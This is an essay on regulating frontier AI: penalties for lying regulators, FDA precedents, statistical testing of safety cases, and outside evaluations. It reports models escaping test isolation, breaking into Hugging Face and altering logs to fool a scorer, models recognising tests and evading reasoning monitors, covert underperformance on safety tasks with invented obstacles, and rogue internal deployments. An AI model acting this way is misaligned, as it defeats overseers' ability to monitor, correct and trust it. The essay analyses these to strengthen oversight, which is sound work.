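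Penalties for causing harm have little effect on developers who think harm is very unlikely. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that taxing AI companies for the harm they cause is inadequate because developers disagree about the risk and regulators can't observe developers' beliefs. It proposes controlled trials before the regulator decides whether to allow release. A penalty for lying depends less on how likely developers think harm is, since even an optimistic developer knows whether it invented a test result.

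When the government fines a company, the shareholders pay, and the executive who lied may already have left with a bonus. Polinsky and Shavell argue that prison can be useful even when the company can afford the fine. An employer can threaten its staff only with lost pay or dismissal, which may not be enough to stop someone who stands to gain a lot from lying.

Higher penalties also give companies more reason to hide their lies. Suppose a company could spend $50 million on concealment to cut its chance of detection from one-third to one-sixth. With a $100 million fine, concealment would save it only about $17 million on average, so it wouldn't bother. With a $3 billion fine, concealment would save it $500 million on average, and the regulator would have half the deterrence it expected. Polinsky and Shavell cite a related concern, that a company may avoid monitoring its employees if it would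 be liable for whatever it discovered and reported.

### Lower penalties for companies that confess

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) propose that a company that confesses should pay slightly less than the penalty it would expect if it kept quiet. If the fine is $900 million and the chance of detection is one-third, a company that stays silent expects to pay $300 million, so it would do better to confess and pay $299 million. Lying still costs almost as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes, but the government saves the cost of finding and investigating the companies that come forward. With AI, an early confession could also give the regulator time to restrict a dangerous model before anyone misuses it.

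The discount for confessing has to reflect how likely the company thinks it is to get caught. If it believes the chance is only 10%, silence costs it $90 million on average, and it won't pay $299 million to confess. A lower penalty for confessing would attract more confessions but also reduce the expected penalty for lying. Whistleblower rewards can help by making companies less confident that they can keep a secret.

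If companies get the same penalty discount for admitting a false claim after an investigation begins as before, they do better to wait and see whether they are investigated. Presto disclosed the truth only after learning of the SEC's investigation, yet its cooperation still helped it avoid a fine.

### Repayment, prison and lost permission

Making a company repay what it gained is not enough to deter lying. A company with a one-third chance of having to return its gain still keeps two-thirds of it on average. The government would have to add a penalty of more than twice the gain, on top of repayment, to make the lie unprofitable. Repayment can still return some money to victims if the company has money left.

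Prison affects the people who made the decision, and it deters even those who can't pay a fine. But it usually requires proof of intent, which prosecutors failed to establish against Acclarent's executives. Prison is also expensive for the government.

A regulator that revokes permission ends the company's future profits from the product, though not the profits it has already made. Revocation also removes the product from sale, which no fine does. The penalty grows with the value of the permission, because a company loses more when the product's market is larger. But if thieves have copied a model, or the developer has published it for anyone to download, revoking permission won't get the copies back.

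Exclusion from public programmes can be even more severe. American health programmes such as Medicare must stop paying for the products of companies convicted of certain crimes, generally for at least five years. This could put a large drug company out of business, and patients would lose access to its medicines, so prosecutors hesitate to use exclusion. CNN reported in 2010 that they had let a Pfizer subsidiary that had never sold any drugs plead guilty to illegal marketing, which spared Pfizer from exclusion. A government that depended on one developer's AI models might be just as reluctant to exclude that developer.

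### Suspending a company's applications

In the late 1980s, investigators found that companies had been cheating to get approval for generic drugs. By July 1991 they had caught eleven companies that had falsified data and four FDA employees who had taken illegal gratuities, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). The agency responded with its Application Integrity Policy, which covers drugs, medical devices and other products.

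Under the policy, the FDA can stop scientific review of any application whose data it has reason to doubt, including applications unrelated to the original lie. If the FDA finds that fraud has made an application's data unreliable, it ordinarily rejects the application or moves to withdraw the approval, even if the company offers to replace the data. The company must submit a new application that identifies what was false in the old one, and a top executive must certify that the new one is true.

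To get its reviews restarted, the company usually has to remove everyone involved from FDA-regulated work and search its other applications for wrongdoing. An outside consultant should take part in the search and send any reports to the FDA and the company at the same time. The company must also commit in writing to a plan for preventing further fraud, and the FDA reinspects the company to check that the plan is working.

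The FDA doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it. According to FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, the manual its staff follow, wrongful acts include omissions and patterns of error caused by negligence or incompetence. Staff generally need evidence of more than an isolated mistake, and usually at least two affected applications. If only one application is in doubt, they normally handle it through ordinary review, unless the problem is company-wide.

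Delay can cost a company that depends on new products far more than a fine. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* records that Diagnostic Products Corporation spent 18 months under the policy, Applied Biotech more than five years and Hill Dermaceuticals about ten. If an 18-month suspension cut an AI developer's $50 billion annual revenue by 10%, as in the earlier example, the developer would lose $7.5 billion. Even with a one-third chance of detection, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion.

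But the FDA has rarely used the policy in recent years. The list names eleven firms, six of them device makers, and at least five of the eleven have gone out of business. Its revision history shows no additions after October 2011. The agency still acts against particular sources of data, as it did with the two Chinese testing laboratories. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions Three Firms Zinged by FDA* (2026) describes letters in which the agency told three firms it could not be sure of the integrity of their study data.

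### Damage to a company's reputation

Customers, lenders and investors can also punish a company that lied. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the estimated loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08, of which Karpoff, Lee and Martin attributed $0.36 to legal penalties and $2.71 to lost reputation.

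Karpoff and colleagues estimated the loss of reputation by subtracting the inflated value and the legal costs from the fall in the share price. Some of what remains may have other causes. For example, companies often lie when their business is deteriorating, so investors may learn about the deterioration at the same time as the lie.

The damage to a company's reputation also depends on whom it wronged. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found that British companies that wronged customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times the size of their fines, but found no such loss when the victims were third parties. An earlier study of environmental violations, which Karpoff also co-wrote, found that companies' market value fell by about as much as their legal costs, leaving little sign of reputational damage.

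A false safety claim could mainly endanger a developer's customers or other people. Business customers may leave a developer that lied about how well it protects their data. But if the developer lied about whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, most of the potential victims aren't its customers, and the customers still have a model that does what they want. A regulator shouldn't count on the market to punish that lie.

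### Why patients usually can't sue for fraud on the FDA

Injured people could add to the expected penalty by suing over the false claim, but the Supreme Court largely blocked such suits in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). The case concerned screws and plates that surgeons implanted in patients' spines. The FDA had refused to clear the device for that use. The Buckman Company, a consultant, then helped the manufacturer get the parts cleared by presenting them as implants for arm and leg bones. Patients who said the device had injured them sued under state law, arguing that it would not have reached the market if Buckman and the manufacturer had told the FDA the truth.

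All nine justices ruled against the patients. The Court held that policing fraud against a federal agency is a federal matter, and that the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish it. The agency may have good reasons not to use those powers in a particular case, and lawsuits in 50 states would interfere with that choice. The Court also worried that companies afraid of such suits would send the FDA large numbers of documents it didn't want, slowing its reviews.

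*Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) offers an economic argument that partly supports the Court. It concludes that the law should block liability for activities with large benefits to others, because the threat of lawsuits would discourage too many of them. Where those benefits are small, it favours liability to discourage excessive experimentation.

The main argument for allowing private suits is that the FDA catches only some of the companies that deceive it. Such suits would give lawyers a financial reason to look for the rest, and could compensate patients, which a fine paid to the government doesn't do. Justice Stevens agreed with the result in *Buckman* but suggested allowing suits when the FDA itself had found fraud and acted on it. A jury would then not have to guess what the agency would have done had it known the truth, he wrote, and the suit would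 support federal enforcement. This would help compensate patients but expose few new lies, since the FDA would have to find each one first.

Injured patients can still sue on some other grounds, such as a defective design, although a 2008 Supreme Court decision blocks many such suits over devices with premarket approval. Whistleblowers can sue under the federal False Claims Act, but some courts have applied similar reasoning to those suits. In 2016 an appeals court rejected a former salesman's claim that the device maker ev3 had obtained an approval by fraud, because the FDA had known of his allegations and left the approval in place.

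## How can a frontier AI safety case be tested?

Penalties do little about a developer that sincerely misjudges its model, so a regulator also has to test the safety case itself, which it can do piece by piece. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the standard the system must meet, such as a maximum yearly risk of disaster. The arguments are claims that together imply the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the system and how much it can improve before the developer has to write a new case. Their example case allows for a year of better prompting and for further training with more than 10% of the computing power originally used.

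If the objective of a safety case is vague, the rest of the case cannot be tested. In its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it does not deploy models with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A regulator cannot test that promise until someone decides how much risk may remain. OpenAI began rewriting the policy in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

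### A claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with enough knowledge of biology to be dangerous. The developer's main claim is that the model's safeguards keep it from giving serious help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer defines serious help as anything that gets a person with a biology degree past a step they could not manage with textbooks and a search engine. It divides the main claim into six smaller ones.

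| Sub-claim | Developer's evidence | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The filter lets through fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests | An automated test | Repeat the test with new requests and read a sample of the raw transcripts |
| Skilled attackers cannot find a reliable way past the filter | A report by testers the developer hired | Bring in other testers, with more time and stronger prompting methods |
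| Staff spot and ban people who keep trying | Figures from the monitoring system | Make repeated attempts from undercover accounts, then review the logs |
| The answers that get through do not add up to serious help | Experts' opinions | Compare people who have the model with people who don't, on harmless tasks that need similar skills |
| Nobody can steal the model and strip out its safeguards | A security audit | Try to break in, and train a copy to stop refusing, to see what a thief would have |
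| The model on sale is the one the developer tested | A signed statement | Compare digital fingerprints of the two versions |

Reading transcripts takes the fewest resources of these checks and would catch a faulty automated grader. If the grader misjudges 5% of replies, a person who reads 100 randomly chosen replies has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one mistake. The regulator should draw the sample itself, since a developer could leave out embarrassing replies.

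The harmless tasks are a weaker check. Researchers can't safely ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to choose substitute tasks, and a model might help more with the real steps than with the substitutes. Training a copy of the model to stop refusing gives a useful upper limit on how much it could help. If experts find nothing dangerous in what even that copy provides, the developer hardly needs the other sub-claims, but if the copy helps a great deal, the safety case depends entirely on the safeguards.

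Outsiders have no good way to confirm the last sub-claim. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, complains that outsiders can't tell whether the system under inspection is the one in use, or whether a transcript is complete. Tang points to operating systems, where publishers can give each component a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash would prove that the developer had not swapped the model, but the filter would need its own hash.

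If the argument needs all six sub-claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 74%. The developer may reply that the safeguards back each other up, but how much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. If the filter misses 10% of attackers and the monitoring misses 10%, only 1% get past both when the failures are independent. But an attacker who disguises a request as vaccine research may fool both at once, so up to 10% could get past. A regulator can check whether the attacks that beat the filter in testing also escaped the monitoring.

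### How many clean tests are enough?

The first sub-claim, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, can be tested statistically. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n trials with no failures. This rate is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

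A run of 1,000 trials without a failure therefore supports only a failure rate below about three in 1,000. The developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support its claim, because a filter that fails on average once in 1,000 requests would still have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. If the filter fails once, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total.

The trials must also be independent. A developer might write 30 questions and have a model reword each one 100 times, making 3,000 requests. If the filter treats all the versions of a question alike, the test amounts to about 30 trials, and a run with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. A regulator would need to see the list of requests, not just the total, to spot this.

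An essay on assurance, *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, distinguishes four claims someone might make after 10,000 clean tests: that nobody saw a failure, that the model passed the tests, that it will not fail in use, and that it cannot fail. The tests establish the first two. They are evidence of a low failure rate in use only to the extent that real requests resemble the tested ones, and no number of tests could show that the model cannot fail.

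### Attackers who adapt

Someone who wants a weapon will soon send requests that don't resemble the tested ones. Suppose the filter blocks all 3,000 test requests, but one unusual phrasing gets past it every time. A random sample would almost never include that phrasing, but an attacker who keeps changing the wording may find it in a week. From then on, the filter's failure rate is 100% for that attacker and, if they post the trick online, for everyone who reads the post.

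The 3/n rule applies to requests drawn at random from a fixed collection, but attackers choose their requests deliberately. AI also differs in this respect from the industries that developed safety cases. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use, under conditions its designers specified, and leave out people who abuse it on purpose. A safety claim about biological weapons is entirely about the risk from those people.

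A regulator can instead measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. It might give ten skilled teams 100 hours each. If all ten fail, the same statistics apply, with each team as one trial, and the regulator can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of similar teams would succeed in that time. To get that figure below 5%, it would need 59 teams to try and all of them to fail, which would take 5,900 hours of skilled work. Even that result would soon be out of date, because attackers will have better AI tools next year and may share what they learn.

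One successful attack is much more informative than many failed ones. A regulator with a small budget would probably learn more from a few determined testers than from another 10,000 automated requests. Automated tests can still show that a filter is bad at blocking even people who make no effort to get around it.

### Choosing the best of 20 tests

Running several different tests and submitting only the best result creates the same problem as retrying one test without penalty. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests by luck, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one. Tests of the same model tend to give similar results, so the true figure would usually be lower, but still above 5%.

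Besides demanding a list of every test, the regulator can rerun the submitted one once with fresh questions and ignore the original result. An unsafe model has the same 5% chance of passing the rerun, so its chance of getting through both the developer's testing and the rerun falls to about 3%. The rerun helps even if the developer hid the other 19 tests, but it only guards against lucky passes. If the developer chose the test because its questions were easy, fresh questions of the same kind will be easy too.

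Regulators can also mistake a safe model for a dangerous one. If they run 20 independent tests on a safe model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one. They should repeat a test that the model unexpectedly fails before acting on the result, unless waiting is dangerous.

### A containment claim that failed

A safety case can also cover a model that nobody outside the company uses. In July 2026, for example, models in OpenAI's internal hacking tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. A safety case for those tests would probably have claimed that the models could not reach the internet, that staff would notice if they did, that the records would show what had happened, and that someone would act on a warning. The incident cast doubt on all four claims.

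OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the models circumvented their isolation. The monitoring also failed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took about a week to learn what its models had done. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible.

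The records were not fully reliable either, because some of the models had tried to alter the logs of their own actions. According to METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to examine part of the incident, the models did this to fool the automated scorer that was grading them. Any regulator that plans to review logs therefore needs copies that the model under test cannot change.

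The most damaging evidence is that OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw models leaving their isolated environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a report from the New York Times, two employees emailed executives months before the breach to say the company was not doing enough about security, and the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

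OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company initially treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later understood that the models had resorted to such methods to solve hard tasks. A safety case that covered only outside hackers, or models that someone had told to attack, would have left this risk out. Testing each sub-claim in a safety case does not help much if the case has no sub-claim about a risk like this one.

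A regulator could test containment claims with drills. It might have a team simulate a model's escape without telling the staff on duty, and time how long the staff take to notice. This would measure how well the company's monitoring works under ordinary conditions, which a description of the monitoring cannot show.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August while it strengthened its safeguards, and published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September. The case has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the details:

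- The company stores every record of what its models do in training, testing and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
- If staff do not respond to a priority alert by a deadline, the training run pauses automatically.
- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
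- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
- If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a fresh security flaw, the company must be ready to pause all the affected runs.

Several of these rules address specific failures in July, including unalterable records for the tampering and automatic pauses for the unanswered warnings. The guidelines also call for public reports on serious incidents and quick notice to outsiders affected by an incident. At the time, OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice.

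On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the rules were working. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the isolation. A model needs a fresh review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, and that the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

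An inspector could easily test the 35-second figure by ordering a stop without warning and timing it. But in July OpenAI took about a week to discover the breach, so a fast stop would have made little difference. How long the company now takes to notice an escape matters more, and only drills or real incidents can show that.

Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and so does the author of the dissenting report, so the arrangement depends on employees feeling free to object. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. One of the three had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. Their account is one side of an employment dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Still, a regulator who relied on the dissenting reports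 would want to interview the people who write them, without their managers present.

### Do safety cases invite false confidence?

The oldest objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop after finding some. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the plane's safety case was full of errors. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for decades.

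Safety engineers call such documents "paper safety". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn that frontier AI developers could repeat the mistake. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when design begins and revise it until the system retires, and what they learn changes the design. Under most proposals for AI, the developer would build and test a model, then argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that passing the final tests is only one part of the argument for its safety.

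They also found weak links in published sketches of AI safety cases. One sketch attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. In the biological weapons example, this would be like attaching the filter's test results to the main claim and leaving out the other five sub-claims.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases is bad for a company's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects such evidence throughout development, so the complaint applies to the AI versions of safety cases, not the method. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less reassuring about practice, because the Nimrod's flawed safety case came from an industry that knew the method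 well.

A second author could argue the opposite case, roughly as OpenAI's dissenting report does. Some AI researchers have proposed full "risk cases" to accompany safety cases. But Feakins and colleagues note that the UK Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The dissenting report therefore has no long record of success. It may work better if a regulator appoints the author, just as auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when factories did not choose them.

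*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the more basic criticism that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies press them to approve, and Westover expects dangerous development to continue "with a stamp of approval". Regulators might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A company that has to stop whenever a test goes badly also has a reason to avoid tests in which its model might misbehave.

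Someone who favours permits could answer that the burden of proof is on the developer, so the regulator should refuse if nobody can make a compelling case. Westover predicts that regulators won't refuse when billions of dollars are at stake. The FDA's record partly supports both sides. The agency does reject applications, but it also approved aducanumab on mixed evidence.

Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases on the more modest ground that an explicit argument lets a reviewer see which assumption is weak, whereas a stack of test reports does not. They concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, although practitioners mostly believe they do. The methods for AI are also still changing. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices companies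 use to manage risk, especially as dangers now appear during development.

### Models that recognise a test

All the statistics above assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. The model may notice that a question is unusually neat, or that the company in the scenario does not exist, and then behave as its examiners would like.

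Suppose a model gives harmful answers to one in 100 requests in real use but none when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In 3,000 trials, it would behave as it does in real use only about 30 times. The chance of no failures in those 30 trials is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If there were none, the developer would sincerely report that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, when it was ten times as high. More tests of the same kind would not help much.

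The problem appears to be getting worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Those monitors are one of the main ways to find out whether a model has noticed a test, since models often say so in their reasoning. The letter from Korbak and colleagues mentions an earlier drop in how well monitors could do this with Astra-class models. A regulator that counts how often a model says it is being tested will miss the cases where the model notices but doesn't say so.

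A model can also hold back for reasons unrelated to tests. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's performance on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as research to make models more capable, but about 10% when they presented it as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was making less effort. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

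The experiment shows that a low score can reflect low effort, which matters for every claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. It doesn't prove that any model has hidden a dangerous ability from a regulator. Regulators could copy the experiment's method by giving a model the same tasks under different descriptions and comparing the scores. They would need about 490 independent tasks under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 16%.

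Extra training can also help check whether a model is withholding an ability. A model that has the ability but withholds it may need only a few examples of correct answers before its score jumps, while a model that lacks it should improve more slowly. In its September guidelines, OpenAI also asks staff to track whether models recognise tests during training and change their behaviour. This is useful, but if the developer then trains the model to stop mentioning tests, the warning signs may disappear while the behaviour remains.

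### Volkswagen and the road test

Regulators have dealt before with a product that could detect when it was being tested. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software to detect when they were undergoing the official emissions test. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. In a laboratory, a car drives on rollers in a fixed pattern and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls when it detected those conditions and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

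More laboratory tests would have given the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University found that emissions were higher on the road by measuring them with portable equipment as the cars were driven. In their 2014 report, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software fix, but California's regulator retested the cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception only after officials made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

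The closest thing to a road test for AI is to examine what a model does in real use. A regulator could review a random sample of actual conversations, with users' names removed, or mix its test requests with harmless ones and send them through ordinary customer accounts. This would be harder than road-testing cars. A biological weapons test has to include questions about biological weapons, which may be enough for the model to detect the test. Real attempts to get help with such weapons are also so rare that a random sample of conversations might contain none. And nobody outside an AI company can buy access to a model that only its staff use, whereas the West Virginia researchers could get cars without Volkswagen's help.

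Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, so the company knew that its test results were misleading. Training can produce an AI model that behaves better in tests even if the developer never asked for this, so the results may mislead the developer before they mislead a regulator. Threats of punishment, which worked slowly on Volkswagen, could influence an AI developer only if the developer had seen signs that its model recognises tests and was tempted to leave those signs out of the safety case.

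## What have outside evaluators of AI companies been allowed to see?

Outside evaluators examine frontier AI in three main ways. They can test a model by sending it requests, much as a customer would. They can read a company's risk report and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Since March 2026, a few have worked inside companies as embedded evaluators, with access to staff and non-public systems.

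An outside tester who sent new requests to the hypothetical developer's filter might find that it blocks 70% of them, not 99%, but wouldn't learn that the developer already knew. An embedded evaluator could find the four bad results the developer left out, but only if the access agreement covered the developer's test records.

### Testing before release

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely and before release. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside testers used their own methods to examine whether the model could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or hack into computers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates.

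Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a model's final version come too late for some dangers. It notes that companies often use a model internally long before release, and that during this time the model might start running without permission or tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and outside testers can't observe those. Apollo is also concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

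Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the incident supports its argument, because the models involved were in internal tests. The argument is weaker for claims about safeguards against misuse by customers. A filter may not exist until shortly before release, so the final version is the right one to test.

### Four levels of assurance

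Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company. At level 3, they make still fewer assumptions, and at level 4 they can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their findings.

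Auditors need more access at higher levels and for audits with a wider scope. This access can include the model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

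A level 1 auditor could rerun the hypothetical developer's test, but might have to trust that the developer had supplied the same filter that customers get. At level 2, the auditor could also question the staff who ran the test and ask for records of other tests. The auditor could be sure that nobody had doctored those records only at level 4. A regulator that suspects applicants of lying would therefore want level 4 assurance, which nobody can yet provide.

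Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which do this kind of evaluation and would benefit from more demand for it. However, the paper places even the best existing work at the lowest level.

### METR's report on four companies

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, published the broadest outside review so far, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

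METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to start one that could withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

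The companies could not veto the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen results from only the other four. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers could not tell if it had.

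Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Refusing payment would not make METR fully independent, because it depends on AI companies for access, much as auditors in Gujarat depended on factories for their fees.

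### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded in one of its published risk reports that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence did not support the conclusion.

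The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, the survey would still have shown unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely.

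Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant, then published a claim that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Asking only these five to reconsider could lower the count of worrying answers but not raise it. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR judged the published claim inaccurate.

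METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence. Its own tests indicated that the model was not capable enough, and the model had been on sale for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. A regulator deciding whether to permit the release would not have had those months of public use as evidence.

Anthropic made no redactions, but it had the right to veto the whole review. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if none appeared.

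METR examined the next report with more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this threshold as requiring progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as a plausible cause.

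Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. People who had only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

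### Inside Anthropic

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded evaluators as having employee-like access, usually in the company's offices. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

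The second took place after the Hugging Face incident, when METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not send requests to the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

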